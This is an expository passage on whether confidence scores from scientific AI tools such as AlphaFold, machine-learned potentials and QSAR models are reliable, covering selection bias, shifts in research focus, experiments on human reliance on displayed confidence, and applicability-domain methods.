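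Using models with different designs doesn't remove every shared mistake. All the reference data come from one standard form of quantum-mechanical calculation, so if that method is wrong about a material, the models can agree on the wrong answer and the test will count it as correct. General-purpose potentials also tend to make materials too soft, and an error in the same direction in every model would cancel out of U, as b did. U was a noticeably poorer guide to the error in a collection of carbon structures than it was elsewhere. Carbon is also the material on which Kurniawan and colleagues' ensembles had failed.

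Still, U was good enough to decide which predictions to rely on. Liu, Wei and colleagues needed reliable data to train a small, fast potential for tungsten. They accepted the large models' predictions where U was low and used quantum-mechanical calculations for the other structures. Most of the 113 structures with atoms forced extremely close together, as happens in radiation damage, had large errors and, correctly, high uncertainty. The new potential needed only 4% of the usual calculations and was about as accurate as one trained on calculations for every structure.

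## What happens when results are selected by confidence

Many projects use confidence scores to choose among candidates. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe AFSample, a method that generates about 5,000 predictions of the same protein complex and ranks them by score. AFSample came first in the category for complexes at CASP15, a 2022 blind prediction contest. Another group used AlphaFold and a similar model to screen 8.3 million pairs of yeast proteins and reported 1,505 new interactions. A third group, which designed proteins to bind chosen targets, raised its success rate 8- to 30-fold by keeping only designs for which AlphaFold predicted an average error below 10 Å between the two chains.

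Selecting by score can mislead users about how good the chosen candidates are. It may also change which proteins scientists study, and therefore which measurements are available to train and test later models.

### Why the highest scores tend to be too high

Suppose that each candidate's score is its true quality plus some random error:

score = truth + noise

Truth and noise are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A candidate that scores 3 may be very good, or it may be fairly good and lucky. Its expected true value is

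score × variance of truth ÷ (variance of truth + variance of noise) = 3 × 1 ÷ 2 = 1.5

The chance that it is really as good as its score is less than 2%.

The score of a randomly picked candidate is right on average because the noise averages out. Picking the candidate with the highest score introduces an upward bias, which grows with the number of candidates. The best score among 10 candidates averages about 2.2, while that candidate's expected true value is 1.1. Among 1,000 candidates, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. The larger search finds a better candidate, but the gap between its score and its true value roughly doubles.

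A developer can remove this bias by reporting each candidate's expected true quality, which here is half its raw score. The candidate that scored 3 then scores 1.5, which is correct on average however many other candidates it beat. More generally, a score has no selection bias if it equals the correct conditional expectation, which is the average true quality of all candidates with the same evidence. pLDDT, as a predicted average grade, is meant to estimate this expectation.

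But the correction is right only for the population that supplied the checked answers. Suppose a user applies the halved score to unfamiliar candidates whose noise has a variance of 4 instead of 1. A raw score of 3 now implies an expected true value of only 0.6, but the tool still reports 1.5. Comparing averages over randomly chosen candidates could miss this, because the average true value and average score are still 0. The overstatement appears among the top-scoring candidates, which are the ones the user wants.

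A cutoff can also fill a shortlist with unfamiliar candidates. Of the candidates that are unfamiliar in this way, 9% have a raw score above 3, compared with 1.7% of the familiar ones, so if half of all candidates are unfamiliar, they make up 84% of the shortlist. A change in the mix of inputs can raise the error rate of any reliance rule, but here the rule itself changes the mix. If premise 4 held fully, the tool would shrink its scores for unfamiliar candidates by the right amount, and few of them would get through. Some protein designers search for inputs that maximise AlphaFold's confidence. Searching for high scores in this way makes the bias worse, because it can find inputs whose scores are far too high.

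How much selecting by confidence helps depends on how well the score separates good candidates from bad ones. AFSample varied AlphaFold's settings to get diverse predictions, and the structures it selected beat AlphaFold's default ones by 0.13 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. But for small molecules in protein pockets, keeping the most confident of several runs helped very little.

The protein designers could tolerate inflated scores if they tested their designs in the laboratory. If 1 in 1,000 unfiltered designs works, a 30-fold improvement raises that to 3 in 100. This makes the experiments far more productive, but the score would badly mislead anyone who used it instead of testing the designs.

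### What a cutoff keeps

A researcher who uses only the protein residues that AlphaFold predicts with very high confidence, meaning a pLDDT above 90, keeps 73% of residues in the bacterium *E. coli* but only 36% in humans, according to figures cited by Terwilliger and colleagues. Part of this difference reflects biology, since many low-scoring human proteins probably contain regions with no fixed shape. The human share is still about twice the 17% of residues that experiments had resolved before AlphaFold 2, according to an estimate cited in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026).

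Test sets are selective too, and many of their complexes resemble the training data. For Runs N' Poses, Škrinjar and colleagues measured the similarity of two complexes by multiplying the share of the binding pocket they have in common by the overlap between their molecules. If a training complex shares 80% of the pocket and its molecule overlaps by 70%, the similarity is 56 out of 100. In the popular PoseBusters set, 87% of the complexes have a similarity above 50 to something in the training data. The same is true of 75% of the molecules in Runs N' Poses, even though all its structures appeared after the training cutoff.

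Laboratories mostly measure complexes that resemble earlier ones, so a threshold that performs best on recent structures has mainly been shown to work on familiar cases. Adding more data of the same kind may not help much. Boltz-2 had over 25,000 more archive entries available for training than Boltz-1. Škrinjar and colleagues found that this made more of the test cases familiar, but they saw no clear improvement on the unfamiliar ones.

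### Whether AI narrows research

Scientists may prefer questions that AI tools answer well, which would concentrate research where data are already plentiful. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for this concentration in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. They used a language model to identify about 311,000 papers that applied AI. A second model placed each paper in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and the researchers compared how widely batches of papers spread out.

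Batches of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than batches of other papers, and the range was narrower in more than 70% of the sub-fields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, so they had a personal incentive to continue. A topic's popularity and funding hardly explained how much scientists used AI to study it, whereas the availability of data seemed to matter a great deal.

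These are associations, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation. AI methods may suit a narrower set of questions. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more cited. The two findings are compatible, since each paper can combine ideas in a new way while the papers as a group concentrate on the same areas. Neither finding is much evidence about confidence scores. Many of the AI methods that Hao and colleagues counted don't produce them, such as principal component analysis, a standard way of simplifying data.

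### How AlphaFold changed which proteins scientists study

AlphaFold allows a sharper test because Google DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predictions at once in July 2021, and their quality varied greatly between proteins. Mohnen and Gans followed 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025. They measured each protein's coverage, the share of its residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, and tested whether the rate of new experimental structures changed more after 2021 for proteins with high coverage. They controlled for lasting differences between proteins, trends common to all proteins, and post-2021 trends that varied with characteristics such as a protein's length and the amount of earlier research on it.

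| Type of experimental structure | Change after 2021, full coverage relative to none |
|---|---|
| All structures | +41% |
| Further structures of a protein already measured | +64% |
| New shapes of a protein already measured | +41% |
| First structure in a family of similar sequences | −49% |
| Folds new to the archive | −62% |

Mohnen and Gans explain this by two opposing effects. A good prediction supplies much of what a first experiment would reveal, so that experiment is worth less. But the prediction also makes it cheaper to study how the protein moves or what it binds. The table probably exaggerates the response in practice, since few proteins have coverage near zero. The difference between the top and bottom quarters of proteins by coverage was 14% for all structures and 21% for further structures of proteins already measured.

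The method compares proteins with one another, so it shows that new folds became rarer among well-covered proteins relative to poorly covered ones, not that biologists as a whole found 62% fewer new folds. First structures of unmeasured proteins also fell with coverage, by an estimated 31%. Mohnen and Gans are cautious about this number because they also found a significant decline when they treated 2016 as AlphaFold 2's release year, so some of the shift had begun before the real release.

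Their most interesting result for judging confidence scores concerns proteins that are remote from any measured structure. High coverage made a first experiment more likely if a protein had a close relative with a measured structure, and less likely if it didn't. Coverage was almost unrelated to how remote a protein was, so AlphaFold is confident about many remote proteins. If the estimate is right, biologists have become relatively less likely to measure these proteins, even though their high scores most need checking.

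Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reach a more optimistic conclusion from 245,396 structures in the same archive. They grouped proteins that share at least 70% of their sequence and called a structure novel if nobody had deposited one from its group before the preceding year. Before AlphaFold 2, the share of novel structures fell by 1.2 percentage points a year. Afterwards the decline stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points higher than if the old trend had continued. The change appeared among proteins with a pLDDT of at least 70 and was largely absent among the rest.

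Different definitions probably explain part of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues count a protein as novel even if it shares 60% of its sequence with a measured one. Mohnen and Gans would place that protein close to existing knowledge, because proteins that share more than 30% almost always have the same fold. Biologists could therefore be measuring more new proteins that are similar to known ones and fewer that are very different. The baselines differ too. Sun and colleagues compare each period with an earlier trend, which might have levelled off anyway, while Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with high and low coverage.

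Sun and colleagues also found that papers citing AlphaFold studied 38% more novel proteins than other papers from the same period. Some of this difference may arise because biologists who had already chosen a novel protein then turned to AlphaFold. Crystallographers need a starting model, and a novel protein often has no measured relative to supply one. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the use of starting models rose sharply after AlphaFold's release, mainly for structures with no similar structure already measured.

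Hill and Stein saw almost no change in the overall rate of experimental structure determination, and little sign that biologists were moving towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts poorly. However, they cite a 2026 study by Qian, which found that structural biologists were moving away from well-predicted proteins, especially those with little downstream demand. Hill and Stein also found that basic research on proteins with no measured structure before AlphaFold rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Early drug testing showed no such shift, but companies often don't publish this work. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 are 9.3% more likely to publish disease-related work, but that work could concern proteins whose structures were already known.

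### Whether the score itself is the cause

None of these studies isolates the confidence score as the cause. Hill and Stein compare proteins by whether they already had a measured structure. Mohnen and Gans, and Sun and colleagues, use pLDDT, but as a measure of how useful a prediction is. A biologist may follow up a high-scoring prediction because of the score itself, or because the predicted structure fits the experimental data and saves months of work, and the outcome would look the same in the archive either way.

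Around 2021, laboratories were also reopening after the pandemic, and better detectors and software were making electron microscopy more productive, especially for large and membrane proteins. Mohnen and Gans control for several of these differences, and Sun and colleagues say they can't fully rule out the effect of the reopening.

To isolate the score's effect, researchers would need cases in which the score changes but the prediction doesn't. They could show the same predictions to two groups of biologists and hide the scores from one. They could also compare proteins just above and just below a conventional cutoff, where accuracy is nearly the same but the label changes from "low" to "confident". Mohnen and Gans got similar results when they replaced the cutoff of 70 with other cutoffs or with the average pLDDT, which suggests that the label at 70 isn't responsible for the whole pattern.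 Biologists could still be responding to the score more gradually.

### How a score can go unchecked

If few new measurements come from low-confidence regions, nobody can find out whether the low scores there are justified. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 predictions, sets aside the 400 below its confidence cutoff, and measures 50 of the rest. If 45 are right, the laboratory has a reasonable estimate of the error rate above the cutoff, about 10%. But it has learned nothing about the 400 it set aside, because its records would be the same whether 5% or 50% of them were right.

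The gap then affects later models. Developers need measured structures to train a score network, test its calibration, and correct it for a new population, so they can't do any of these for a kind of protein that nobody measures. A new model may give such proteins better or worse scores than the old one, but its developers couldn't tell which. Its published calibration could even improve, because the test set would contain more of the proteins that laboratories prefer to study.

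Training data can also be selected by confidence. Mohnen and Gans note that AlphaFold 2 learned partly from its own high-confidence predictions for proteins without measured structures. This gave the model many more examples, but filtering by confidence can't remove errors that the model made with high confidence.

Laboratories also have little incentive to fill the gaps. In Mohnen and Gans's model, a new structure has some value τ to later prediction systems, and the laboratory or its funder receives only a share θ of it. The missing reward is

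(1 − θ) × τ

If a remote protein's structure is worth $100,000 to later systems and the laboratory captures 10% of that, it goes unrewarded for the other $90,000. A laboratory that chooses projects by their benefit to itself will then tend to pass over the remote protein. Mohnen and Gans don't estimate these values, and they stress that the experiments AlphaFold encourages are valuable too. Newer models need data on bound molecules and changes in shape, and the archive is gaining both.

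### Choosing experiments where the model is uncertain

Active learning uses uncertainty in the opposite way, to choose the next experiment. The model makes predictions, the scientist tests some of the most uncertain ones, and the developer retrains the model on the results. Low confidence is then a reason to test a candidate rather than discard it.

Liu, Wei and colleagues did a single round of this to build a tungsten potential, and measured the result. They ran new calculations only where existing potentials disagreed, and needed 4% of the usual number, with little loss of accuracy.

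Proteins are much harder to study this way, because many are hard to measure. From 2000 to 2017, the Protein Structure Initiative, a large American programme, chose proteins from families with no measured structure. According to Mohnen and Gans, fewer than 3% of its targets ended up in the archive, at roughly $66,000 to $138,000 per structure. Choosing targets only by lowest pLDDT would also waste many experiments on stretches with no fixed shape, because the score doesn't distinguish them from stretches that have a fixed shape the model can't predict reliably.

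Active learning can also miss confident errors, because scientists who measure only the cases where the model reports high uncertainty never test its confident predictions. These errors can persist through every round. To find them, scientists would also need to measure some high-scoring predictions, chosen at random from the population they intend to use. If 5% of the high-scoring predictions were wrong, 60 random checks would find at least one error about 95% of the time.

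## How people act on a displayed confidence score

Premise 5 of the argument for tool AI is that users heed the confidence score, checking or discarding answers that score low. Researchers test this by giving people a task, an AI's answer and its confidence score, then recording their final answers. Nearly all participants so far have been members of the public or medical staff. There appear to be no controlled experiments with chemists or structural biologists, so any conclusion about AlphaFold users is an extrapolation.

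*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) is an early example. In it, 72 online workers judged whether people in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000, based on eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. They gave their own answer first, then chose between it and the AI's. Half of them also saw a well-calibrated confidence score, given as how many times out of ten the AI was right on similar people. The researchers spread the test cases evenly over the range of confidence. On these cases, the AI was right 75% of the time and the workers 65%.

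Workers who saw the AI's confidence score switched to its answer more often when the score was above 80%, while those who didn't see it switched about equally often at every confidence level. But seeing the score didn't make workers' final answers more accurate. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, who did slightly worse than the AI even where its confidence was low. Workers who relied on their own judgement because the score was low therefore usually replaced a doubtful answer with a worse one. Where confidence was high, the workers and the AI mostly agreed anyway.

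So a warning helps only if the user has a better way to judge the prediction, such as running an experiment. A biologist who just looks at a low-scoring structure and decides whether it seems plausible may be in much the same position as the census workers.

### Whether people notice a misleading score

The confidence score in that experiment was accurate. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of inaccurate scores. In the study, 126 people tried to identify cities from photographs with the help of an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

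| Average stated confidence | How often people adopted the AI's answer | Gain in accuracy from the AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

When the stated confidence was ten points too high or too low, people lost around 40% of the benefit. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one recognised the problem, and most thought the stated confidence was about right.

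In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was over- or underconfident and gave them feedback on practice tasks. About three quarters now described the AI's confidence correctly, but their results with it didn't significantly improve. Participants came to distrust the AI's answers as well as its score, and they rejected good advice.

People did much better in the experiment in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026). Two hundred members of the public each completed 50 trials. In each trial, they saw a flash of coloured dots, the AI's answer about which colour had more dots, and its confidence score. They then judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether it was. The numbers of dots were equal, so the score was the only clue. At first, people took a stated confidence of 50% to mean that the AI was right about 65% of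 the time. With an overconfident AI, their judgements improved from 55% correct in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, and with an underconfident AI, from 62% to 88%. They struggled only when the researchers reversed the score so that high confidence meant a wrong answer, and 44% of that group failed to learn the pattern.

The two studies' results probably differ because learning to use the confidence score was much easier in the dot task. The score there separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer would have scored 97%, and participants had no opinion of their own to rely on instead.

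Users of co-folding models could perhaps learn the same kind of lesson, for example that an ipTM of 0.9 means something different for Chai-1 and for Protenix. But they would need feedback, which a crystallographer gets within a project and someone who downloads a prediction for an unmeasured protein may never get. Feedback on familiar proteins could even mislead, because a user who learns from it that high scores are reliable has no obvious reason to doubt them on unfamiliar proteins. The participants learned to shift the whole scale up or down, but a score that is right on familiar proteins and too high on unfamiliar ones needs a different correction for each.

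### Trained professionals

Medical researchers often recommend confidence scores to reduce overreliance on AI. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, for instance, reports carcinomas that pathologists missed because of AI assistance and suggests adding confidence measures. Few have tested whether the scores help. Of the 45 clinical studies in the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, only two examined the effect of showing clinicians how certain the AI was. One found that showing the AI's certainty improved diagnoses overall, but that clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain.

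*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative recent experiment, a randomised trial with 30 American pharmacists. The pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in a bottle with a reference image and accepted or rejected the bottle. Each did 100 checks alone and 100 with an AI that recommended accepting or rejecting the bottle. Half of the pharmacists also saw a histogram of 50 repeated predictions by the AI, which was narrow when the AI was certain and spread out when it wasn't.

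| Share of correct decisions | No AI | AI without histogram | AI with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI rejects it (22 bottles) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI accepts it (2 bottles) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI accepts it (60 bottles) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects it (16 bottles) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

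(The pharmacists working alone saw a different set of bottles, so the first column has one figure for all wrong drugs and one for all right ones.)

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists when the AI approved a wrong drug. That comparison rests on very little data. Two bottles and 15 pharmacists make 30 decisions per group, so the difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is two decisions. The other rows are more solid. Together they imply that pharmacists with the histogram accepted about 18 wrong drugs out of 360, compared with 34 without it, and needlessly rejected about 86 right ones out of 1,140, compared with 52. The histogram seems to have made people more cautious in general, even about correct answers. In a pharmacy this is probably worthwhile, because it prevents one dispensing error for about every two extra needless rejections, but overall accuracy went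 down.

The accuracy of the displayed uncertainty is hard to judge because the paper doesn't report its calibration and the researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong. This selection reduced the AI's accuracy from 98% to 79%, so pharmacists saw far more errors than the tool would make in practice.

Clinicians also became more cautious in a breast ultrasound experiment reported in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025). The 28 participants, mostly radiologists, used an AI that was 81% accurate, though the paper doesn't report how well its stated probabilities matched its accuracy. When the AI put the probability of its diagnosis below 90%, participants agreed with it slightly less, by 0.19 points on a five-point scale, and took longer to decide. The paper also reports that high AI confidence reduced accuracy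 through overreliance, but the evidence for this is weak. The fall was only 1.5 percentage points, and it is hard to see why the same analysis treats a larger fall, of 8.7 points at low confidence, as statistically insignificant. All participants also went through the stages in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

### When no warning appears

These results support premise 5 for low scores, since people do respond to them. That support doesn't extend to unknown unknowns, where the user sees no low score and may take its absence as approval.

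*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell et al., 2026) came close to testing how people respond when an AI's errors carry a low uncertainty score. Five medical experts saw nine images of blood cells, each with the AI's classification and an uncertainty score. Six classifications were wrong, three with high uncertainty and three with low. The experts agreed with the wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. That total combines high- and low-uncertainty errors, and there was no comparison group without scores, so it shows only that experts can still accept wrong answers when they see a score.

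Larger effects come from experiments in which the AI gave an answer without a score. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

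An AI's output can also change how people act on a case without changing how they classify it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents who received wrong risk estimates changed the patient's management to match the estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had still categorised correctly. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, other residents revised their classification in 9.7% of readings after seeing the AI's output, but revised their confidence in 19.2%, mostly upwards. Some of these changes may come from looking twice, because no group reread the images without AI. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) warns that people's confidence in themselves might follow the AI's. If it does, they lose an independent way to judge whether to believe themselves or the AI.

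Dermatologists tended to resist an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, those who were right kept their diagnosis 86% of the time when the AI contradicted them, and those who were wrong accepted its correct advice only 10% of the time. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked pharmacists' eyes and found that they looked at the photograph of the pills as often with the AI as without it. Displaying the AI's uncertainty made them look at the images for longer.

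One likely reason for the difference is how easy the check is. A pharmacist can tell in seconds whether two photographs of pills match. Rating a mammogram takes judgement, which a suggestion can sway. A predicted protein structure is even harder to check by eye, because the user has no image of the real one to compare it with. If the medical results carry over, biologists would act more like the radiologists than the pharmacists.

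### How a better score can give a worse result

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 predictions, of which 100 are wrong. Under its reliance rule, it tests the 200 with the lowest scores by experiment, which finds every error among them, and accepts the other 800. With the old score, 50 of the accepted predictions are wrong. The scientists know that the score is mediocre, so they check the accepted predictions themselves and catch 60% of these errors, leaving 20. A new score then puts more of the errors among the lowest 200, so the laboratory accepts only 30 wrong predictions. But the scientists are impressed by the new score and stop checking, so all 30 errors remain, 10 more than before.

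| | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions among the 800 accepted | 50 | 30 |
| Error rate of the reliance rule | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| Share of these errors that the scientists catch | 60% | 0% |
| Errors that remain | 20 | 30 |

Any published test of the new score would show an improvement, yet the laboratory ends up using 50% more wrong predictions. In general,

errors that remain = errors among accepted answers × (1 − share that users catch)

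so here the new score is an improvement only if the scientists still catch at least a third of the accepted errors. Stopping isn't necessarily foolish. It saves 800 inspections at the cost of ten more errors, which is worth it if an error costs less than 80 inspections. The danger is that they stop without making that comparison, because the score feels like a check that somebody has already done.

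The experiments don't settle how far vigilance falls. Pharmacists caught 81% of wrong drugs when working alone and 77% of those that the AI without a histogram approved, so they would stay well above the one-third mark. The least experienced radiologists got 20% right when the AI was wrong, so they would fall below it.

### False warnings

Users may also start ignoring a score that raises too many false alarms. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* notes that some clinicians dismissed alerts, and that trust could collapse after an error even when the AI was performing as well as expected. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) asked 30 pharmacists to rate their trust after every bottle, and found that a mistake by the AI lowered trust more than a correct recommendation raised it.

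Lower trust did not make the pharmacists ignore true warnings. The AI recommended rejecting 38 of every 100 bottles, and 16 of those 38 recommendations (42%) were false. Pharmacists still rejected 92 to 96% of the wrong drugs it flagged and overruled most of the false warnings.

This is encouraging, but the conditions were favorable. The session lasted about an hour, and nearly a quarter of the bottles contained the wrong drug. Lester and colleagues cite a rate of 1.5% for dispensing errors in real pharmacies. At that rate, an AI that flagged the same shares of right and wrong drugs as in the experiment would be wrong in about 94% of its warnings. The actual model is far more accurate, so a smaller share of its warnings would be wrong. Nobody seems to have tested whether people would keep checking for months when wrong drugs are so rare and false warnings so common.

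False warnings can also do harm when people believe them. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. The false marks had no effect on the very experienced readers.

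Scientists may believe a false warning and discard a good structure. They may also look for a reason to ignore a warning, and their motive to do so is much stronger than in the pill bottle case, because checking a structure takes far more time and money than looking at a bottle again. Nobody seems to have measured either reaction in structural biology.

### What is known about scientists

In *An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold*, Rosignoli, Pacelli and colleagues (2024) warn against relying on ready-made structures without critical judgement. They also ask how people from different academic backgrounds use these structures, but leave the question open and have no data on users. Their own article illustrates that even specialists can read the score loosely. They report that AlphaFold raised the structural coverage of human proteins from 10 to 58% with "high-accuracy" models, meaning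 those with a pLDDT above 70. That cutoff includes many residues of the kind that Terwilliger and colleagues found well out of place.

A more serious misreading is to take a high pLDDT as proof that a whole protein has the right shape. The score is local, so it can be high even when two domains (sections of the chain that fold separately) are at the wrong angle to each other. AlphaFold reports uncertainty about that angle separately, as the predicted aligned error (PAE), which it also uses to calculate ipTM. Someone may also take a high ipTM as evidence that two molecules bind, but ipTM doesn't estimate whether they do. It is unknown how often scientists make either mistake.

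Some scientists have used confidence scores well, to choose an experiment rather than to replace one. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a group that screened 70 proteins involved in copying DNA for partners of a protein called DONSON. The group built a model of the complex from the most confident predictions, then found evidence for it by pulling the proteins out of solution together and by mutating the predicted contacts. Another group predicted how the protein midnolin binds its targets, and confirmed that binding failed when they altered or deleted the predicted site. Both examples come from a review of AlphaFold's successes by its developers, so they don't show how often scientists use the scores this way.

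### Training, explanations and required checks

Supporters of tool AI can answer that people misuse scores because they haven't been taught to read them. The best evidence is the dot experiment, in which ordinary people learned to correct a misleading score in about nine minutes. A laboratory could offer the same practice with proteins whose structures were measured after a model's training ended, showing the prediction and score and then the measured structure.

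General instruction about AI has a poorer record. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* cites one study in which teaching clinicians about AI didn't affect their trust in it, and two in which clinicians who knew more about AI made decisions that were no better or were worse. Feedback may not be enough either when people already trust the tool. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions, likely because they assumed someone had already validated the system, since nobody had told them otherwise. Stating plainly what a score has and hasn't been tested on would at least remove that assumption.

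Explaining the AI's answer can backfire. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time, although they knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time and could have roughly matched that by always agreeing with it. An explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate. Wang and colleagues instead explained the AI's uncertainty by showing which features of the cell had caused it. This made experts less confident in wrong answers that already had high uncertainty. For wrong answers with low uncertainty, the effect was mixed, and in four of 15 responses the expert became more confident.

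Required checks don't depend on what the user notices. Some crystallography programs cut out regions with a low pLDDT and also use the PAE to split a prediction into domains, so that a wrong angle between the domains does no harm. But these steps act only on low confidence, so they can't catch errors that score well. Somebody has to inspect accepted predictions to find those. If the laboratory in the example required its scientists to keep doing this, and they still caught 60% of the errors, the new score would leave 12 errors instead of the old score's 20. The work would be safer, but the score would no longer save the time that makes people want to rely on it.

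## Limits of use set outside the model in regulated chemistry

Chemical regulators have had agreed rules since 2004 for narrow models called QSARs (quantitative structure–activity relationships). These models predict a property such as toxicity from a molecule's structure, so regulators can assess untested substances. A QSAR will return a prediction for any molecule, but its training set covers only a small fraction of possible chemicals, as *Prediction of Acute Mammalian Toxicity Using QSAR Methods* points out. The rules therefore require someone to state which chemicals the model applies to.

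The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 industrialised countries, has principles for judging models that predict the properties of chemicals. According to its *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), a model should have a defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined applicability domain, suitable measures of performance and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism behind its predictions. The applicability domain is the range of structures and responses in which the model makes predictions "with a given reliability". Developers can choose how to draw the boundary, but they must describe it clearly enough for an assessor to tell whether a substance falls inside it. Models generally perform better over a narrower domain, so a model's published accuracy means little to a user who doesn't know which chemicals the developer excluded.

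### Leverage

A common way to draw the boundary is leverage, which measures how far a molecule is from the centre of the training data. The developer describes each molecule by numbers called descriptors, such as its weight or how readily it dissolves in fat. The training molecules form a table X with one row each. For a new molecule with descriptors x, the leverage is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

XᵀX records how widely the training molecules spread along each descriptor, and how the descriptors vary together. Its inverse sets the scale, so that a given distance counts for more in directions where the training molecules are tightly bunched. *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption* uses the usual warning threshold,

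h* = 3(p + 1)/n

where p is the number of descriptors and n the number of training molecules. If the model includes a constant term, the average leverage of the training molecules is (p + 1)/n, so the threshold is three times the average.

Suppose there are ten training molecules and one descriptor, fat solubility, with two molecules at each of the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each row of X holds a 1 for the constant term and then the solubility v. The entries of XᵀX are 10, 30, 30 and 110, and multiplying out the formula gives

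h = 0.55 − 0.30v + 0.05v²

The usual threshold is 3 × 2/10 = 0.6. Some chemists use 2.5 instead of 3, which lowers the threshold to 0.5, as in *Computer-Aided Strategy on 5-(Substituted benzylidene) Thiazolidine-2,4-Diones*.

| Fat solubility of new molecule | Leverage | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | Inside | Inside |
| 5 | 0.30 | Inside | Inside |
| 6 | 0.55 | Inside | Outside |
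| 7 | 0.90 | Outside | Outside |

The molecule at 6 is more soluble than anything in the training set, but it still counts as familiar because it falls within the usual threshold, which is set by convention.

Leverage also misses gaps in the middle of the data. If five training molecules had a solubility of 1 and the other five a solubility of 5, a new molecule at 3 would have the lowest leverage possible, although no training molecule had a similar solubility. Because the formula uses only descriptors, not measured toxicities, it can't identify regions where the model has plenty of examples but fits them badly.

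### Distance to the nearest training compounds

Another method avoids the problem of gaps by comparing a new molecule with its closest neighbours in the training set. Chemists often represent a molecule by a fingerprint, a list of the structural fragments it contains. The Tanimoto (or Jaccard) similarity of two molecules is the number of fragments they share divided by the number that appear in either. If one has 12 fragments, the other has 10, and they share 8, the similarity is 8/14, or about 0.57.

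*Explainable Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models for Predicting TAS2R-Bitter Molecule Interactions* (2024), a study of bitter taste receptors, averages a molecule's similarity to the five most similar training compounds. It takes a threshold from the lower end of these averages for the training and test compounds, and treats any molecule below it as outside the model's domain. *Prediction of Acute Mammalian Toxicity Using QSAR Methods* describes a model with the limit built in. The model predicts a chemical's toxicity as the average toxicity of the three most similar training chemicals, and makes no prediction unless all three are similar enough.

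A threshold taken from the spread of familiar molecules is close to the rule that theory supports when a known gap separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but no such gap is known between chemicals. The threshold marks where the data thin out, which may not be where the model starts to fail. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) addresses this by training a second model on examples labelled as inside or outside the domain. The second model accepts a new input if the training data are dense enough around it.

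### Whether predictions outside the domain are worse

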